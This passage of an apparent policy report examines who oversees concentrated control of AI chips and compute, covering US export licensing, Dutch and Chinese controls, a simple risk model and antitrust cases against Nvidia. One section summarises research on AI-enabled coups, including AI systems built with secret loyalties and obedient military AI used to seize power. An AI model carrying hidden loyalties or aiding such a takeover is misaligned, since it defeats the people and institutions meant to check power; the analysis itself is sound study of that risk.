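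The bill would let officials locate a chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to confirm it had a valid licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could then cut off a customer years after the sale. This would be a far greater power than refusing a sale, and foreign governments would have good reason to object. Engadget reports that the Chinese government already worries about hidden vulnerabilities in H200s that pass through the United States.

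Customer checks by cloud companies reveal who is using a chip remotely, which the chip's location does not. The November rule makes suppliers look into who owns or controls the customers of a foreign data centre, including through intermediaries. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. That presumption gives suppliers a strong reason to cooperate, but also a reason to turn away small or unfamiliar customers, since losing a sale may cost less than an investigation.

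To show that they had no knowledge of a violation, exporters also need to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia, which already examines the finances and building plans of many buyers, may therefore learn more about its customers' customers. The rule gives officials more information about the market, but it may also add to the power that suppliers have over customers from knowing their plans.

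A user's identity is also a poor guide to what they use compute for. A Chinese university modelling proteins counts towards the same threshold as a military contractor. The only important exception based on purpose is for systems that solely rank or recommend products and content.

### To whom BIS answers

BIS answers most directly to the president, who can overrule its decisions or let other departments take over its work. BIS announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This shows that others in the government could correct BIS when it was slow. But they acted after the press had reported on Megaspeed, and they answer to the same president who had approved the H200 sales.

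Congressional committees can obtain export licensing records, which are normally confidential, under the Export Control Reform Act. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the act to publish the H200 approvals. He also asked BIS for the results of its end-use checks on AI hardware in Asia, including any checks it had cancelled, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread That Could Unravel Much* (2026). The public learned of the approvals six months after the last one, too late for Congress to influence the decisions.

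Congress would have more influence if it were notified before a decision. The law already requires the president to tell two committees in advance about any change to the export regulations and to explain the reasons, but it sets no minimum notice period. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require a briefing at least 30 days before the Commerce secretary changed the definition of a restricted chip. The briefing would have to cover the effect on Chinese AI companies and on China's military. For the first 30 months, the secretary could not change the definition and would have to refuse every licence for restricted chips, including the H200, which is well above the bill's limits.

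The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as drafted for introduction, goes further by applying the 30-day period to individual licences. Two committees would receive the application, the proposed conditions, the name of the end user and the analysis behind the decision. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce American buyers' access to chips or components, including high-bandwidth memory. The bill would also cancel existing licences for China. The committees could not veto a licence, so Congress would have to pass a law within a month or persuade the administration to change its mind. Still, officials who must give written reasons before they act have more cause to make sure those reasons are good.

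Congress was considering several such bills in early December 2026.

| Bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Gives Congress notice of chip licences and restricts remote access | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Match Act | Presses allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools | Cleared for the final defence bill |
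| SAFE Chips Act | Bans sales of advanced chips to China and freezes the limits for 30 months | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS clear authority over remote computing | Not passed |
| GAIN AI Act | Puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |

The first three have a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. Eastland reports that the House and Senate leaders and the relevant committee chairmen have approved them. The administration has not endorsed the measures, but the White House added the remote-access provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

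Courts play a much smaller part. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an American agency to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and defend its decision if someone sues. The Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly all decisions made under it from these requirements. A company that BIS wants to fine is entitled to a formal hearing, but one that is refused a licence can appeal only within the Commerce Department and can't ask a judge to rule that the refusal was arbitrary. It may be able to argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, but those claims rarely succeed.

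The exemption let BIS issue the January rule on the H200 without inviting comments first. The November rule has already taken effect, though BIS is accepting comments on it until January 2027. BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for all of the November rule. In most fields a court would soon settle this, but here a challenger would first have to get around the exemption.

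Supporters of the exemption reasonably argue that judges lack the intelligence reports behind a refusal, and that a lawsuit could expose those reports or delay an urgent control. But Congress could allow limited review without abandoning secrecy. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, called the same exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary. It recommended repeal, with court review designed to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security. Congress kept the exemption when it wrote the 2018 act.

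Courts play little role, so private access to officials matters more. According to Eastland, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the bill, told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have required exporters to certify that American buyers had priority. In January 2026 BIS required a similar certificate for H200 sales, but as part of a rule that opened the Chinese market and that BIS could change without asking Congress.

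Some contact between BIS and Nvidia is necessary, because officials need engineers to tell them what effect a threshold would have. It becomes a problem when the company can also discuss investigations of its customers. CBS's sources said repeated meetings with Nvidia executives preceded the cuts to investigations, and one of them said Nvidia's general counsel and Kessler spoke several times a day. If this is true, it looks like capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The November rule is some evidence against full capture, since it restricts a market Nvidia wanted, but other departments wrote it.

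### The Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the company's more advanced immersion machines, and a year later it took over from the United States the licensing of two older models. The trade minister answers to parliament for these decisions, and a Dutch exporter that is refused a licence can file an objection and then go to court. On paper, this gives ASML a right to challenge its government's refusals that Nvidia does not have.

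That right protects ASML only against Dutch decisions. Under the Match Act, American officials would negotiate with allies first and apply American controls to foreign toolmakers if the talks failed. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned that servicing outright. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. If the bill passes, an important part of its business could depend on American officials whom neither the Dutch parliament nor a Dutch court can question.

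The Dutch government went much further with Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which no Dutch government had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions he considered harmful. He said he feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. Wingtech denied wrongdoing and accused the Dutch government of political bias.

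The public learned of the minister's order only on 12 October. By then the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam had suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang, at the request of other Nexperia managers. The court examined his conduct and the company's, but not whether the minister was right to use an emergency law. In February 2026 it ordered a full inquiry into Nexperia's management.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers on several continents warned of shortages within weeks, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. Farrell and Newman's theory explains the outcome well. The Netherlands had authority over Nexperia's headquarters and China over its packaging. Once both had acted, neither half of the company could supply customers on its own. Retaliation restrained the Dutch minister faster than parliament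 or any court did, but it hurt carmakers and their workers.

### China and gallium

China produces nearly all of the world's new gallium. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium exports, and customs recorded no exports that month while companies waited for approval. Exporters had to name the final user and describe the intended use. Like the American licence application, this information shows the government who depends on the material.

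On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned gallium exports to the United States. It also forbade companies in other countries to pass Chinese gallium on to American buyers, claiming the same kind of authority over foreign firms that it criticises the United States for using. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept the licence requirement. The end date keeps pressure on buyers, who know that China can let the suspension expire.

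A Chinese exporter that disagrees with a refusal can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and cannot be appealed in court. The American system is similar, since an exporter there also has to appeal within the administration. The main difference is that China has no institution as independent of the government as the American legislature, press or electorate. American legislators published BIS's approvals and are close to changing its powers, journalists quoted officials who accused their own leaders, and voters had just given the opposition control of Congress.

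Only Americans have these advantages, however. A data centre operator in Malaysia or a chip designer in Israel can comment on the November rule before BIS's January deadline, and its government can complain, but neither the company nor its government can make BIS respond.

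## How accountability changes the risk of concentrated control

An overseer can reduce abuse by stopping a company or government that misuses its control of a supply bottleneck, and by discouraging others from trying. Both depend on whether the overseer finds out in time and can then act.

### The chance of unchecked abuse

Let p be the chance that a holder attempts an abuse in a given year, d the chance that an overseer detects the attempt in time, and s the chance that the overseer stops an attempt it has detected. The overseer then stops a share ds of all attempts, so the chance of unchecked abuse is:

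p(1 − ds)

The table shows the result for three kinds of overseer if p is 10 per cent. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances for the chip industry.

| Overseer | d | s | Chance of unchecked abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed, weak powers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.0% |
| Well informed, weak powers | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.4% |
| Well informed, strong powers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9% |

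Disclosure without sanctions does little to reduce the risk. In this example, it nearly doubles the chance of detection but lowers the risk only from 8 to 6.4 per cent. Even perfect detection would leave the risk at 6 per cent, because the overseer still couldn't stop most of what it detected. Strong powers are also not enough without information. With a 50 per cent chance of detection (d) and a 90 per cent chance of stopping what is detected (s), the risk is still 5.5 per cent.

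Both weaknesses have occurred in practice. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes how the chemical company DuPont contaminated the water supply near its factory in West Virginia. DuPont delayed liability by more than 30 years by hiding crucial information and using trade secret law as protection. Courts could have punished the company, but they had little information to act on.

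The US Federal Trade Commission had information about Google's conduct and did not act on it. Its staff concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly over internet search, but the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the case. Zingales wonders whether the 427 White House visits by employees of Google and associated entities between 2009 and 2015 played a part. The number of visits doesn't show that they did, and the commissioners may simply have disagreed with their staff. He also cites a 2015 study by Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. This is better evidence, though banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways besides lobbying.

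AI developers publish safety policies, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers. Seven scored zero for the involvement of internal auditors, and only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 per cent for having a board committee responsible for AI safety. Developers may have checks that they haven't published. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends independent oversight bodies with subpoena power, and refers to earlier proposals for bodies that could also impose sanctions. An overseer needs both powers, because subpoenas help it detect abuse and sanctions help it stop the abuse.

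Strong oversight is more valuable than the table shows, because it also deters attempts and so lowers p. Suppose a successful abuse would earn a company $100 million. If the overseer stops 36 per cent of attempts (0.9 × 0.4), the fine has to exceed about $178 million before an attempt loses money on average. If it stops 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), a fine of about $23.5 million is enough. If this persuades half of the would-be abusers not to try, p falls to 5 per cent and the risk of unchecked abuse falls to just under 1 per cent. But deterrence works only on a holder that expects to pay, and a government that no court can fine has much less reason to make this calculation.

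### Suppliers in sequence and suppliers that can replace one another

The danger also depends on whether customers can manage without a particular supplier. Suppose three sole suppliers work in sequence, as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia roughly do, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping supply in a given year. Customers get their chips only if all three keep working, so the chance of a stoppage is:

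1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Now suppose three suppliers make the same product and each could meet all the demand alone. Customers lose their supply only if all three stop:

0.1³ = 0.1%

The first calculation slightly overstates the risk in the real chain, because a foundry can keep using the lithography machines it already owns if ASML stops delivering new ones. The second understates the risk, because real competitors seldom have as much spare capacity as it assumes. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out in 2026, so none could have replaced another. If three equal suppliers are all working at full capacity, customers again have a 27.1 per cent chance of a shortage, although they would usually lose a third of their supply rather than all of it.

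Suppliers do not always fail independently. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each supplier's 10 per cent risk come from a single event that would stop all three, such as an earthquake. The chance of losing three interchangeable suppliers at once rises from 0.1 to about 2.1 per cent. If production instead needs all three suppliers, the chance of a stoppage falls from 27.1 to 24.1 per cent, because more of their failures happen together and any one of them would have stopped production.

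One reason suppliers fail together is that they operate in the same place. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that too much AI computing is in a few places, including Northern Virginia, North Texas and Phoenix. A customer that rents from two cloud companies gains little protection from a regional power failure if both run its work in Virginia. Competitors may also share a supplier. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML for EUV machines, so a chip designer that switches from one foundry to another still depends on ASML.

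The law can have the same effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI models, describes how businesses on the major cloud platforms all lost access to certain models at once. The duty to comply fell on the models' supplier, so a customer could not have kept access by using a different cloud.

One advantage of a chain of sole suppliers is that any of them can block an abusive buyer by refusing to sell. If three suppliers each independently have a 30 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 65.7 per cent chance that at least one will, leaving the buyer with no chips. If the three were interchangeable, all of them would have to refuse, and the chance would fall to 2.7 per cent. To refuse an abusive buyer, a supplier has to know what the buyer intends and be willing to lose the sale. A sole supplier can also block a customer that has done nothing wrong, so its customers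 have more need of someone who can review its refusals.

### Which of the three dangers accountability can reduce

Accountability helps least with supply failure. An earthquake can halt production at a company with only one factory, however honest and well supervised the company is, and a court order won't repair the damage. An overseer can require the company to keep stocks or build a second site beforehand, which may be very useful, but customers are then protected by the stocks and the second site rather than by oversight itself.

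The formula fits market abuse best. A company that shuts out a rival usually does so for money, and a large enough fine can make that unprofitable. Competition also protects customers, because they can leave. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, concentrated power does most harm where people can't understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or have someone review it. Customers can negotiate or leave only if suppliers compete, and they need an overseer to get an explanation or a review. Competition and oversight can each partly make up for weakness in the other.

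Accountability matters most, and is hardest to achieve, when the risk is political domination. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and most other countries get such AI through online services. In June 2026 the American government made exceptions to its model controls for trusted partners, so it could restore their access first. As with chip licences, a country left out can't make American officials justify the decision.

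Concentrated control does not necessarily end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to powerful AI is automatically safe, and that anyone predicting a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. The argument about AI-enabled coups is an attempt at such an explanation.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

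Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In April 2025 the three researchers thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but acknowledged wide disagreement about this.

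Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to run the country and workers to keep the economy going. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back.

Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson also explains why a small part of an army can sometimes succeed in a coup. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting fellow soldiers and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who prefer the old government may not realise they are the majority, and asking one another is dangerous.

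Advanced AI could make much of this cooperation unnecessary:

- A leader could replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone.
- Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government or army later adopts.
- A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a takeover, hack military equipment or design weapons.

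In the formula, soldiers and officials are overseers when they report an illegal order or refuse to carry it out. Replacing them with obedient machines would lower both d and s. The replacement wouldn't have to be complete. Davidson suggests that secret control of 10 per cent of military AI systems might be enough, if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Forethought worries mainly about leaders of AI companies, military officials and heads of state seizing power. Davidson thinks military coups are very rare in mature democracies, and worries more about elected leaders gradually removing the limits on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. A head of state could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and Davidson thinks programming them this way might be legal under current American law.

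This argument's historical claims have much better support than its predictions. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so historians know a good deal about how plotters win soldiers over. The claims that AI will be able to replace those soldiers and that only a few people will control the best systems are forecasts, although rising development costs and possible government centralisation are sensible reasons to expect the second. Forethought illustrates the danger with invented scenarios, which show how these developments could combine but are not evidence that they will.

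### What it implies for chips and computing

Anyone with a copy of an AI model needs chips to run it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies at once, if AI is as efficient as the human brain by then. If this is roughly right, someone with a large share of the world's chips could have an enormous AI workforce, much larger than that of someone with access to a model but few chips.

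Senior managers can influence how a company divides its computing capacity, and might direct more of it to their own projects. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to tell outsiders who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much compute. It also suggests that more people should have to approve projects that need a lot of compute. A developer that is already ahead could extend its lead by buying more chips or by lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

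Applying the argument to chip suppliers and licensing offices requires a further inference. Nvidia can affect who gains an exclusive lead by delivering chips to one developer before another, even if it doesn't run a model itself. A government can do the same by refusing export licences to foreign developers or reserving domestic capacity for a project it controls. These powers could help create the conditions for a coup, but a supplier's power over its customers falls far short of control over an army.

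In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar names chip supply chain companies and their host governments among those who could become far more capable than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that some actors could secure semiconductor materials or sites for power stations before others recognise their importance. Such an early purchase might look ordinary, so an overseer could miss it.

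Hadshar also takes seriously the objection that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group gained so much power, so people should be able to unite against it. She replies that events may move too fast, that wars or unemployment may distract people, and that those with influence may accept money to go along. People may also not notice, because deals between companies and decisions about compute are usually private. Her reply makes it plausible that people would fail to unite, but doesn't show that this is likely. It also gives some support to disclosure, since people can't unite against something they don't know about.

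Forethought accepts that a leader determined to seize power could remove many safeguards along the way, but argues that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Removing that chance would lower the risk even if a determined plotter could get around the safeguard. Some safeguards would also be harder to remove because another powerful party depends on them. For instance, a government that still respects the law can't rewrite a contract with an AI supplier on its own.

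### When the overseer is a state with an army

A state that oversees AI companies also commands police and soldiers, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people who might seize power. Giving the state more control over chips could therefore make the worst outcome more likely, even as it reduces abuse by companies. Large companies can buy a lot of influence, but Zingales notes that they can't wage war or legally detain people.

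In a reply to Zingales, the free-market institute AIER argued that he had overlooked de facto government control of corporations, and that misaligned incentives could produce such control without any conspiracy. A company that needs licences and contracts may do what a president wants even if the state owns none of its shares.

Oversight is best divided among several institutions. Forethought recommends that legislative committees and courts supervise any central AI project, ideally with allied countries, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. If three independent institutions each have a 40 per cent chance of stopping an abuse, there is a 78.4 per cent chance that at least one will. With d at 0.9, this lowers the risk of unchecked abuse from 6.4 to 2.9 per cent. The institutions have to be independent, because three agencies whose heads all depend on the same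 president may provide little more protection than one.

### When companies capture their overseers

Zingales worries about what he calls the Medici vicious circle, after the family that ruled Florence. A company uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money. Market power makes this easier because a dominant company can promise jobs or support for many years to come. It also gives the company more reason to try, since it has more to lose if politicians turn against it.

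His clearest example is the East India Company, which the English Crown founded in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company lent the British Treasury £3.2 million and obtained a renewal of its monopoly, part of which lasted until 1833. By 1764 it also effectively ruled Bengal, without having to answer to the people there. After a drought in 1769 it raised its land tax, and by Zingales's account more than ten million people died in the famine that followed.

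Modern corporate influence on government is usually less visible. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, a tiny part of its $80 billion revenue. Zingales argues that such figures understate the influence of large companies, because officials know who might employ them later. For example, while Robert Rubin ran the US Treasury, he supported a change in banking law that Citigroup needed. A few months after leaving office, he joined Citigroup at $15 million a year. An official in his position can see the possibility of such a job without anyone mentioning it, though this doesn't prove that Rubin expected one.

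Capture can undo most of the benefit of oversight. If it reduces s from 0.9 to 0.4, the risk of unchecked abuse rises from 1.9 to 6.4 per cent, even though the overseer is as well informed as before. It could also reduce d, because an official who doesn't want to find abuse may not look hard for it.

Zingales thinks capture can be avoided. In the early twentieth century, the American government reduced the political power of business by banning corporate donations to federal candidates, strengthening competition law and breaking up large financial groups. He also wants business to keep some influence, because a state without organised opposition may seize property or abuse its citizens. Ideally, neither the state nor companies could dominate the other. The history is encouraging, but those reforms took about four decades, which may be too slow to help chip customers.

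### When oversight protects large companies

Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to help them comply with complicated rules than start-ups can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over access to compute could lead to regulatory capture by established AI companies, suppress academic and open-source research, and help authoritarian governments. According to the paper, better engineering alone can't remove these dangers because someone still has to decide who gets access.

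Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from regulation. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules for these chips alone would leave almost all computing unaffected. A US executive order of 2023 was narrower still, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations per training run for some of its rules. That much cloud computing then cost at least $100 million, far more than a typical start-up or university laboratory could afford.

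A fixed compute threshold covers more organisations as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million after four years, and many more companies could afford it. Sastry and colleagues therefore want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year. These reviews help small companies only if the regulator is willing to raise a threshold that the largest companies it regulates would prefer to keep.

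### When there is only one holder

Concentrating control in one holder creates a single target, however well that holder is supervised. Forethought warns that a central AI project would make the government and army dependent on one supplier. If the project's systems had a hidden loyalty or a security flaw, everything that used them would have it too. Hiring several military contractors wouldn't solve this if they all used the project's AI to design their weapons. Outsiders would also struggle to check the project, because nobody else would have comparable AI.

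Supporters of centralisation can reply that one site is easier to guard than many, but whether one site is safer depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into one very secure data centre, or an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking into each of three less secure ones. If the attacker wants to steal a model and all three sites hold a copy, three sites are worse, because the chance of at least one break-in is 14.3 per cent. If the attacker wants to shut down all the computing capacity, three sites are much safer, because the chance of breaking into all of them is about 0.01 per cent.

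A central project might also reduce competitive pressure to cut corners on safety. Forethought admits that weighing these risks is complicated, but still advises against centralising AI unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers. Hadshar prefers an international body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, that would hire several competing developers. The case for several holders is stronger for computing capacity than for secret models, because supply failure is one of the main dangers.

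### Private and public holders compared

The formula also helps to compare private and public holders, whose overseers tend to fail for different reasons.

| | Private company | Public body |
|---|---|---|
| Common temptation | Raise prices or weaken rivals | Reward supporters or coerce opponents |
| Main obstacle to detection | Trade secrets | State secrets |
| Who can stop abuse | Courts, regulators and legislators | Courts, legislators and voters |
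| How oversight fails | The company influences its overseers | The government controls its overseers |
| Access to force | Usually only through a state | Direct, or through the rest of the government |

A company that controls chips or compute at least has a potential outside overseer, because the state can fine it or change the law. Its own directors may be a weaker check. Zingales says that American directors rarely lose elections and are most likely to lose their seats if they criticise the chief executive. He concludes that they are accountable to nobody, which is too sweeping because shareholders can sue them in some circumstances, but such lawsuits do little for customers.

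A public owner of computing capacity need not make a profit, so it could serve universities or small companies that a private supplier would put last. But somebody still has to write the rules for sharing that capacity, and *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that public computing cooperatives move the risk of capture to whoever writes them. National AI programmes have a similar problem, because a government may come to depend on the domestic companies that build them. Lovén offers this as an opinion, without data on how often it happens, but it is a good reason to ask who makes the rules before assuming that public ownership has solved the problem.

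Public and private control can also have similar results. Zingales contrasts communist dictatorships, where the state took over economic power, with places such as the Congo under King Leopold II, where a private owner took over the state. In both cases the same people controlled the wealth and the institutions that should have restrained them. For chips, the overseer's independence therefore matters more than whether a company or a government controls the supply.

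### Safeguards against centralised power

Sastry and colleagues see benefits in governing compute but warn that the controls could become dangerous. A switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely might also let a hacker do so, and a database of who uses AI chips would be a target for thieves. Companies could try to turn government powers against their competitors, and a government could use those powers to suppress dissent or entrench inequality.

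In 2024 they still considered control over computing fairly widely distributed, except in the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres. They saw no sign that computing providers were using their power for political ends, but thought this might change. Ownership of AI computing has become more concentrated since then, so their warnings have become more relevant.

The proposed safeguards would exclude small-scale computing, require regular reviews of the rules, and limit what regulators can learn and do. Hardware might one day let a regulator confirm that a company had followed a rule without seeing anything else about its work. The safeguards would allow preventive controls only where the harm could be too great to compensate afterwards, such as a catastrophe or a threat to national security. Courts can deal with most other harms through fines or damages. This limit on preventive controls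 would rule out many uses of chip controls, including any that merely gave domestic companies a commercial advantage.

They also want the law to limit which controls a regulator can impose, on whom, and what information it can demand. Their other safeguards concern how the regulator makes decisions:

- public comment on proposed rules
- protection for whistle-blowers
- internal inspectors general and advocates for consumers
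- review by courts
- advisory boards and public reports

Whistle-blowers, inspectors and public reports make an abuse easier to detect, but someone else usually has to act on the information. Court review is the most important check because a court can stop the abuse. An advisory board is weaker because a regulator can ignore its advice. The American system for licensing AI chips largely lacks both court review and any general requirement to seek public comment.

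Sastry and colleagues would put these safeguards in legislation where possible, which would stop an agency from dropping them when they became inconvenient. They accept that regulators need some freedom to respond to new technology. Congress could let the regulator change technical thresholds, which go out of date quickly, without letting it decide whether anyone may challenge its decisions.

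## Competition law

Competition authorities can examine how a chip company treats its customers and rivals, which export offices and securities regulators have no duty to do. Their two main tools are merger review, which can stop a company from buying more control over a market, and action against abuse of dominance (which American lawyers call monopolisation), which can end or punish the misuse of control a company already has.

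### How the two instruments work

| | Merger review | Abuse of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a case | The merging companies, which must report large deals; some authorities can also call in small ones | An authority, often after a complaint; customers and rivals can also sue |
| What the authority must show | The merger is likely to harm competition | The company is dominant and has excluded rivals or, in the EU, exploited customers |
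| Usual duration | Weeks for a simple deal, a year or more for a difficult one | Several years, and often more than a decade with appeals |
| Main remedies | Blocking the deal, selling part of a business, promises about future conduct | Orders to stop, fines in Europe, compulsory licensing, occasionally a break-up |

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the job of reviewing mergers. Companies must report most deals worth more than about $130 million and wait 30 days before completing them. Officials can lengthen the wait by demanding more documents, but they need a judge's order to stop a deal. The European Commission can block a deal itself, and the companies can then appeal to the EU's courts.

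American officials are reconsidering what companies must report about mergers and share purchases. A federal court struck down the FTC's revised merger notification form, and the FTC's appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026). The antitrust agencies have also asked for comments on the exemptions for minority stakes and for shares bought "solely for investment". Changes to these exemptions could matter a good deal to Nvidia, which has bought shares in many of its own customers.

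Dominance is lawful in itself. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that a company may have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, as long as it did not gain or keep the monopoly by excluding rivals unfairly. Nvidia's 86 per cent share and high margins alone would not be enough to win a case against it in the US. EU law does forbid a dominant company to charge unfair prices, but the Commission seldom brings such cases, partly because it would have to work out what a fair price was.

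Illegal exclusion of competitors has become somewhat easier to prove in Europe. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €4.125 billion fine on Google for the conditions it had attached to its Android software. According to Mondaq's *Google Android*, the court confirmed that the Commission need only show that the conduct was capable of excluding competitors. The Commission does not always have to prove that an equally efficient rival would have been excluded, which is difficult to prove where customers already depend on one company's software.

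The Commission had made its Android decision in 2018, so the appeals took eight years. At its current pace, Nvidia would release eight new generations of chips in that time. Intel's case took even longer. AMD complained about Intel in 2000, and the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for rebates and payments that kept computer makers from using rival processors. The EU's courts later annulled the part of the decision about rebates, as Mondaq's *Intel saga may finally be at an end* recounts. In December 2025 the General Court cut the fine for the remaining conduct to about €237 million.

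American cases are not much faster. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, more than a decade after the FTC had dropped its own investigation. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Large official fines are mainly a European deterrent, because the US government normally can't fine a company in a civil monopolisation case. Customers and rivals can, however, sue for three times their losses.

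### The American investigation of Nvidia

The Justice Department began examining Nvidia under President Joe Biden. In 2024, competitors claimed Nvidia threatened to penalise customers who bought rival products, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia faces antitrust probe over AI GPU dominance*. Officials asked whether Nvidia had pressed cloud companies to buy several of its products, and whether it charged customers more for networking equipment if they wanted AMD or Intel accelerators. Nvidia denied the claims, saying it obeyed all laws, competed through "decades of investment and innovation" and left customers free to choose.

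The investigation has continued under President Trump and grown to cover Nvidia's acquisitions and investments, two people familiar with it told NDTV. They said officials had also explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. This is the most serious known question, because in a shortage customers may care more about getting chips than about their price. Nvidia declined to comment.

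Officials would need Nvidia's order book to prove such a practice. If cloud companies that bought Nvidia's networking consistently got their accelerators months earlier than others whose buildings were equally finished, that would be strong evidence of tying. But Nvidia says it serves the customers who can use chips soonest, and customers who order complete systems may well be ready sooner. Officials would probably need internal messages as well as delivery dates to tell the two explanations apart.

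The department is also examining Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia bought what Groq called a "nonexclusive" licence to its technology and hired Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer. Such deals often avoid the automatic review that a merger would get. According to *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* in The Indian Express, the department opened its inquiry soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information.

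Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* puts the price of the licence at $17 billion, though other reports say $20 billion. Investors had last valued the whole of Groq at about $7 billion. Nvidia therefore paid more than twice that for a licence Groq could also sell to others, which is hard to explain unless it was paying for Groq's staff, or to keep a competitor from hiring them. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal called such arrangements "de facto mergers". But Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it was raising another $350 million, partly from Nvidia. An Nvidia spokesman called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

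The Indian Express's sources thought the department might fine Nvidia but would probably leave the deal in place. The usual fine for failing to report a merger would hardly matter. At the 2025 rate of a little over $53,000 a day, a full year of violation would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the lower reported price. Undoing the deal would be difficult because a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer.

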